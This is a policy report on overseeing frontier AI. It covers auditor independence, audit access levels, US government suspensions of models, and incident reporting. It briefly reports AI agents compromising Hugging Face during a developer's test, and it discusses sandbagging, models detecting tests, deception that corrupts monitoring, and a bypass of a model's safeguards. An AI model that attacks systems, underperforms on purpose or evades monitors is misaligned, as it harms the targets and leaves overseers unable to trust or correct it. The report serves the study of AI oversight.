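Developers' first reports of these incidents were incomplete, and in one case misleading. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said on July 21 that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" were behind the attack. Most readers would have taken "pre-release" to mean that OpenAI planned to release the model. According to the August report, the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

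Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low because its July search of about 141,000 transcripts left out a group of tests that also had internet access. The company discovered these tests in August while collecting transcripts requested by METR, an outside investigator, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

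Both companies published early and corrected themselves, which is better than waiting months for a complete account. But an emergency order has to rely on what is known in the first few days. An official acting on July 22 might have blocked the release of OpenAI's next model but left the prototype running inside the company. OpenAI did not stop all work on the prototype until July 25. To decide what to halt, the official would have needed a list of every model in the test and everywhere a version of each was still running.

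## Evidence on whether paid auditors report what they find

An outside auditor could give officials a more reliable account of a model than the developer's own, but only if the auditor reports what it finds. In most industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. If an auditor tells the regulator that Calloway's safeguards are poor, Calloway can hire a more lenient one next year. An auditor who wants the contract renewed therefore has a reason to be generous, even if nobody offers a bribe.

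### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and air emissions, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested whether auditors would be more honest if factories no longer chose and paid them.

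Hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

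The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
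- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories kept dust and soot from boilers within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

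| Share of dust readings just below the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80% but did not end it, as the table shows. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

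Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

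The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to about 0.11 standard deviations. They can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them all together. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests this change helped on its own. They tentatively put the cost per factory at $1,300, including what the factories spent on cleaner equipment, and the benefit at $7,300.

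### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest. The result on emissions also applies to AI developers. An honest audit will change Calloway's behavior only if a bad report leads to serious consequences, such as an emergency order or a lost contract.

The back-checks are much harder to copy in AI audits. A college could repeat an auditor's reading with the same instruments at the same pipe, so a big difference was good evidence that the auditor was wrong. But two honest teams can get very different scores from the same AI model because one put more effort into eliciting its capabilities. If a regulator paid auditors to match a back-check, it might reward them for using the same weak method as the checker.

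A regulator could still back-check simpler facts. It could rerun Calloway's test on a saved copy of Alder to see whether the reported score was real, or confirm that the auditor had read the incident log it claimed to have read. It could also give auditors a model with a known hidden ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in its auditing game, and see which of them found it.

Another difference is the number of clients. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each equally profitable, and an honest bad report loses the one it concerns. A false report keeps that client, but with probability q the regulator discovers it and revokes the auditor's licence, which loses all of them. The honest auditor keeps n − 1 clients, while the dishonest one keeps (1 − q) × n on average. Honesty therefore pays when

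n − 1 > (1 − q) × n, or equivalently when q > 1/n.

An auditor with 15 client factories has a reason to be honest if the chance of discovery is above 7%. With two clients, the chance has to be above 50%, and with one client, even certain discovery only makes honesty and dishonesty equally profitable. Very few AI developers are big enough to need an IVO under the FRONTIER Act, so many IVOs might have only one or two clients of that size. The threat of losing a licence would then be fairly weak, unless the IVO had other business to protect or its staff faced personal penalties.

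Random assignment avoids this problem because the client can't dismiss the auditor. Auditors would need longer assignments in AI than in Gujarat, since they may take months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits.

### How checking failed at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do some certification work on its behalf. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the planes crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down.

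The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames the 737 MAX crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the company it oversees. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the investigation also found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

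Some of the most important information never reached the FAA. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, while federal guidelines assume four. Boeing did not share the result and, as Business Jet Traveler notes, had no duty to do so. The committee also found that some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them on to the agency.

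The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, reached a similar view. It found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the arrangement did not ensure that Boeing's certification staff were independent enough. But it also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so a compliance audit might have found nothing wrong.

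Boeing's certification staff worked for the company they were checking, so they were more like Calloway's own testers than like an IVO. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a developer's own tests than against hiring outsiders.

### How credit ratings failed before 2008

Credit rating agencies are a closer match for IVOs. They are separate companies that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, investors originally paid for ratings through subscriptions, but in 1970 the agencies began charging borrowers instead. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* reports that these fees came to nearly $5 billion a year by 2006.

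Before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave inflated ratings to securities built from mortgages. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found several causes, including the agencies' drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models and too few resources. Federal rules made things worse by allowing some institutions to buy only securities with good ratings, which gave the banks selling them more reason to push for good ratings. Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, quotes a second official inquiry, whose majority, with four members dissenting, called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction".

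Payment was only one of these causes, and an honest agency with a bad model would also have got many ratings wrong. But a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, provides separate evidence that payment mattered. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

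The reforms that followed left this conflict largely in place, according to Insurance Journal (2011). The Senate subcommittee suggested that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, an approach similar to paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat. Accuracy is easier to measure for ratings than for AI audits, because a regulator can count how many borrowers later failed to repay. If an AI auditor wrongly clears a dangerous model, regulators may never discover the error, or may discover it only when the model causes a disaster.

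Regulators can also rely too much on private judgements. Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair, told the inquiry that many regulators, including the SEC, had wrongly assumed that top-rated securities would always be easy to sell. A Secretary of Commerce who treated a favourable IVO report as proof of safety could make a similar mistake.

### What different kinds of access reveal

Honest auditors can report only what they can see. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished between auditors who can only query an AI model, those who can also examine its internals, and those who also have the developer's records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction.

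An auditor with black-box access can only query Alder, and so learns how it responds to the queries the auditor thinks to try. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how Alder works, such as its written reasoning, which may include a suspicion that it is being tested. White-box access includes the weights and all of Alder's internal activity, so the auditor can look for signs of sandbagging that never appear in its answers.

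None of this would reveal that Calloway had trained Alder on questions from the test or had a more dangerous model it hadn't released. To discover either, the auditor needs "outside-the-box" access to training data, logs, internal documents and staff. This access also includes versions of the model that don't refuse requests, and permission to train the model further. Further training was the method that worked best in the auditing game.

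An audit can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, an audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Settings can matter as much as the model, and a company may relax a filter or add a tool soon after the audit.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how far readers can trust an audit. The costs below are their rough guesses.

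| Level | Usual length | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training logs; incident records; staff interviews | Secret models or training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
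| 3. High | Several years | Full model internals; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and, with a lot of investment, levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest. They recommended level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 in the near term for the leading ones.

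Developers worry that giving auditors deep access could leak trade secrets or model weights. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises or on its devices. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have also tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the tester's questions, though so far only on small systems that customers don't use.

### The AI audits completed so far

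Brundage and colleagues write that nearly all outside checks of AI developers up to January 2026 were tests of models. They knew of none that had examined a developer's safety culture. This is partly because companies had made few claims specific enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

Three assessments from 2025 went further than usual:

- OpenAI showed outside experts earlier drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. The drafts dealt mainly with whether further training could make the model more dangerous. The experts responded with criticisms and recommendations.
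- Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards.
- METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and also considered what later models might be able to do, based partly on what OpenAI privately told it to expect.

In one assessment, METR also read an unredacted safety document, so it could tell the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. This is useful and doesn't require the company to publish its secrets. But METR relied on the company's word for much of what it couldn't check, as auditors at level 1 generally do.

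Assessors had much less time and access in ordinary assessments. These rarely lasted more than a few weeks, and some lasted only days. Developers set low limits on the number of queries, changed models during testing, or swapped in weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy. Many also refused to rule out training on the assessors' questions, which could spoil later tests. Confidential contracts often limited what the assessors could publish, so outsiders know little about what many of them found.

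Auditors got better access in 2026, at least after incidents. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it saw far more than a level 1 audit normally includes, though only about that incident. Apollo Research's short test of GPT-6 Astra was closer to a typical audit. Apollo admitted that its results were inconclusive, which is a mildly encouraging sign of its honesty.

AI audits have no equivalent of the Gujarat back-checks, so nobody can say how often worries about future access, like those METR admitted to, lead auditors to soften their findings.

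### How far the FRONTIER Act would protect auditors' honesty

The FRONTIER Act's main safeguard is licensing, but the Gujarat trial gives little reason to expect much from a licence alone. The auditors there also had to qualify and could lose their certification, yet they falsely cleared nearly three readings in ten. A licence deters dishonesty only if someone is likely to discover it, and the bill doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of an IVO's tests.

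The bill bans compliance audit fees that depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but Calloway could still pay this year's fee in full and hire a different auditor next year. Rating agencies agreed to a similar fix in 2008, when New York's attorney general had them charge for their work upfront, but they would still have wanted to win the next deal.

Access at any time is probably the bill's best protection. It would give an IVO a right that METR and Apollo have never had, and the IVO could come back when something changed. The Boeing case suggests that a right to ask isn't enough, because an auditor won't ask for a test result it doesn't know exists. Congress could also require developers to hand over unfavourable results without being asked.

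The last safeguard is a yearly report to Congress by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the report would cover the state of the IVO market, how independent IVOs are from the AI industry, and how to keep them independent. It could show, for instance, that one IVO earned nearly all its income from one developer. It would be much less likely to expose a particular false report by an IVO, and Congress would have to act before any problem it identified was fixed.

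Financial auditing has had stronger supervision than this since 2002, from a body that inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues note that its inspectors still find carelessness and box-ticking. They want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

The continuous access in the bill is closest to their level 3. They think someone other than the audited company must pay for audits at that level, but the bill has each developer retain its own IVO. They mention insurers, a regulator-run fund and an industry levy as alternatives, but don't recommend one because there is so little evidence on which would work.

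Cost is not a good reason to avoid a levy. The developers that would need an IVO spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take

$5 million / $3.3 billion ≈ 0.15%

of that spending, and back-checks on a fifth of the work would add very little.

Other proposals address parts of the problem. Illinois's SB 315, which the state's legislature passed in 2026, would make auditors disclose their conflicts of interest and methods and require a named lead auditor to sign the report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The developer would still hire the auditor. The committee's analysis also describes Anthropic's proposal, which includes pooled funding for evaluators and would let them publish criticism of a developer if they left out confidential information. A publication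 rule like this would have made it harder for OpenAI to limit METR to thirty quotations.

### Private auditors or public ones

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, under public supervision. Governments struggle to match private salaries and can be slow to adopt new methods. Private organisations can specialise, as Apollo does in deception and SecureBio in biological risks, and a lead auditor can bring several of them into one audit. Developers would also pay for the audits, rather than taxpayers.

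The argument from skill is weaker than it sounds. The field probably had only a few hundred full-time staff in January 2026. METR had at most about 50 and Apollo about 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. California business groups described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing AB 1405, the state's auditor registry. If a law suddenly required many audits, both kinds of auditor would probably do some of them badly.

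Governments can also pay technical experts more if legislators allow it. The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years and let it exceed normal salary limits for such experts, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

A public auditor has no client to lose, can use classified information, and can have legal powers that no private firm should have. But the FAA, also a public body, deferred to Boeing even though it didn't depend on Boeing for fees. It grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already acted. Years later, an audit still found weaknesses in its oversight of Boeing's production, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals could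 put similar pressure on its own testers to defer to those companies.

Unpaid researchers are a useful addition because they have no client or minister to please. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for them, since testing a model's weaknesses can violate its terms of use. But these researchers usually have only black-box access, so they can't replace an auditor who reads the company's records.

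The Gujarat trial suggests a way to divide the work between private auditors and independent checkers. Private firms did the regular factory audits, and engineering colleges checked their results. The colleges never audited those factories for pay, so they had no customers to protect. In the US, private IVOs could do the long audits while CAISI repeated a random sample of their tests. This would need far fewer public staff than auditing every developer directly. CAISI would need a legal right to the same models and records as the IVOs, because its current agreements are voluntary.

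## The government suspensions and delays of 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export-control rules to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models stayed offline for almost three weeks. That month the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In December, news reports said the government had asked both companies to pause research on breaking encryption. Officials had no AI law to rely on in any of these cases.

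### How the suspension unfolded

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was for general use, and Perez explains that it passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

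| Date (Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet Commerce Department officials |
| June 26 | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
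| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The 90-minute deadline was for Anthropic to withdraw the models itself. The order came almost three hours after that deadline and took effect immediately.

Each side blames the other for what happened in between. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both this account and that of a source familiar with Anthropic, who said that nobody had told the company of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand.

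The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei realised the order would have this effect, he called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who replied that this was the goal.

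### An export rule used as a shutdown order

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

The government did not publish this letter, and Just Security could only infer that it probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a later analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, confirms that it did. The letter cites a part of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China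 and Russia.

Neither ground fits the order well. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in three published opinions that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Most of Anthropic's customers use its models this way. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality.

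A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, so the courts may never decide whether it had.

The order was also poorly suited to the reported danger. An American criminal could have exploited the weakness as easily as a foreign one, so a rule based on nationality made sense mainly as a way to take Fable offline for everyone.

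The order's coverage of Mythos 5 is harder to explain, because that model's vetted users already had fewer safeguards to get around. Officials may have had a separate worry about China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had ended that access without needing a threat.

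### What the government disclosed

In his letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that it knew of no harm.

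Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software flaws, and that recalling models on this basis "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic later published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In Amazon's tests, Fable had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

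If that is right, suspending Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, which concerned only what Amazon had found. The same weakness might also have exposed abilities that only Mythos-class models have.

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 100 security researchers objected to the ban (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the official's account doesn't include the results or make clear whether the tests came before the order.

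A suspension of a day or two would have been defensible on this evidence, because the warning came from a credible source and officials needed time to find out how far the weakness went. Almost three weeks is much harder to defend. Officials could have checked Anthropic's main claim fairly quickly by giving the same tasks to GPT-5.5, and they have never said whether they did.

### How the models came back

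Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. A US official told Axios that the US testing body CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged the first changes inadequate, so Anthropic made more.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The company also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is harder to see why Fable had to stay offline until Anthropic replaced them.

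Blocking 99% of attempts gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a person who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for misuse. It suspects no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such techniques. The government therefore had to decide how much protection was enough, but it published no standard.

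Access returned in stages, and around 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but starting with it was reasonable because officials had approved each organisation. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

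In his June 30 letter, Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as the reason for lifting the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company would look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

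Besides fixing one weakness, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power. Many people who want better oversight would welcome these promises, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The proposed criteria are how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. The two sides could have debated these scores if they had already agreed on a scale, but they had not. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained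 of Anthropic's "lack of seriousness".

### Political leverage or a real concern

Critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, because the two had been in conflict for months. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought contract terms that would bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk". eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* adds that a judge blocked the federal ban in March as "First Amendment retaliation", and that an appeals court sided with the military in April.

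Some of what officials and their allies said in June also had little to do with software. "They screwed us," one official told Axios. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences", and suggested that a change of attitude might resolve the dispute. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave the government extra leverage. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

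There is also good evidence that the concern was real. The warning came from Amazon, which had a financial stake in Anthropic's success. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who took Amazon's call, had earlier helped repair relations with Anthropic. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so officials had reason to take a weakness in Fable's safeguards seriously. Sacks and the White House both denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

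Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit a model of similar ability, which suggests a wider policy. But the request to OpenAI came before launch, while the order to Anthropic removed a product people were already using.

Most plausibly, a real warning started the episode and distrust of Anthropic made officials quicker to use such a drastic measure, though the published evidence can't prove this. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery". The government could clear up much of the doubt by publishing its test results, with dates, alongside rival models' results on the same tests.

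The government needed no new shutdown power for its actions in June, and refusing to create one would leave the export rules in place. Opponents of such powers can cite June as a warning of how officials might use them, but a statute that required published reasons and quick court review would make a political order harder to disguise. A company about to sell shares might still give in to the threat of such an order.

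Using a shutdown power for political ends would also damage the testing it depends on. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), an unnamed source said that Anthropic had completed testing with the government before the launch and had approval to release Fable. If cooperation gives so little protection, developers have less reason to report weaknesses that officials might otherwise never find.

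### What one order can prove

The June order proves that the US government can get a model running on its developer's servers withdrawn worldwide within a day. Nobody knows what attackers would have done with Fable in those weeks, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. A lack of attacks since July wouldn't prove that the order was unnecessary, because Fable came back with a stronger classifier.

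Whether the June order was purely political or entirely sincere, a single order is also very weak evidence of how often officials would abuse a shutdown power. If only 1 in 20 such orders were political, there would still be a 5% chance that the first one was. If 19 in 20 were political, there would still be a 5% chance that the first one was sincere.

The public cases may also be unusual. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If the report is right, outsiders are judging the government's use of this influence from only a few of its decisions.

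### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month, but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company complied but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on July 9, after a delay of about two weeks.

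This was a much more proportionate step than the Anthropic order. Nobody lost a tool they relied on, and testers gained time before the model spread. But neither "Mythos-like" nor the tests that GPT-5.6 had to pass had a public definition. OpenAI assessed that the model fell short of its "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that date from 2024. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but the request was not entirely voluntary. The company had just seen the government force a rival's models offline, so it had good reason to expect an order if it said no.

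Officials also missed a danger inside OpenAI during the review. Two days after the general release, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype began compromising Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. While officials were deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI was already running it internally with reduced safeguards.

### The request to pause cryptography research

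The December case concerned research that might help attackers break encryption. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the report at the time (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

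According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. VandeHei reports that the administration asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether all the companies agreed.

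Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on December 5 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026).

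If the NSA did make the request, it had a better reason for secrecy than the Commerce Department had in June, because the details could help someone attack systems still in use. Even vague warnings caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which cryptocurrency prices plunged and security experts struggled to judge the threat.

A pause would help most if organisations used the time to replace the vulnerable encryption. The NSA publicly called for that replacement on December 2, and the two companies plan to finish moving their systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027. But if a foreign laboratory is close to the same discoveries, a pause would mainly deprive defenders of early warnings. Continuing the research under tighter security would make sense if the security could prevent theft, but no outsider can check whether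 it could.

### How the three cases compare

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Cryptography research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Anthropic's tests; no government results | OpenAI's own assessment | The companies' statement, without methods |
| Stated trigger | None in the letter; officials later cited a way around the safeguards | "Mythos-like" ability, according to a source | Reportedly the companies' own findings |
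| Proportion | Severe: customers worldwide lost access for almost three weeks | Moderate: a launch limited for about two weeks | Narrow: one field of research |
| Review | Courts, though the order ended quickly | No order to challenge | No order to challenge |
| Conditions for reopening | Reported only when the controls ended | Further testing, with no published standard | None published |

The June order did the most damage and had the least convincing public evidence behind it, but it was the only one of the three actions that anyone could challenge in court. When a company agrees to a government request, its customers have no order to challenge, and the company may prefer not to complain. An official who wants to avoid scrutiny therefore has a reason to try a request before issuing an order.

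Congress could require officials to put such requests in writing, with a reason and an end date. If a request is for a delay like that of GPT-5.6, officials could publish it immediately with a list of the remaining tests. If it concerns cryptography, they could send it to a court or a congressional committee that can read classified evidence, and publish it once the vulnerable systems have been replaced.

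## Whether a running system can be stopped in time

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of receiving the government's order. This was easy because the company controlled access to the models and obeyed. Stopping a system in time requires people to notice the danger, decide to act and shut the system down before the harm is done. Past incidents show how often people manage this, though most of them involved much simpler systems.

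### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

Perez searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, for cases in which a system was stopped. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately coded 1,400 incidents under a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. Perez then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

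In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping centre ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The centre took its robots out of service within days.

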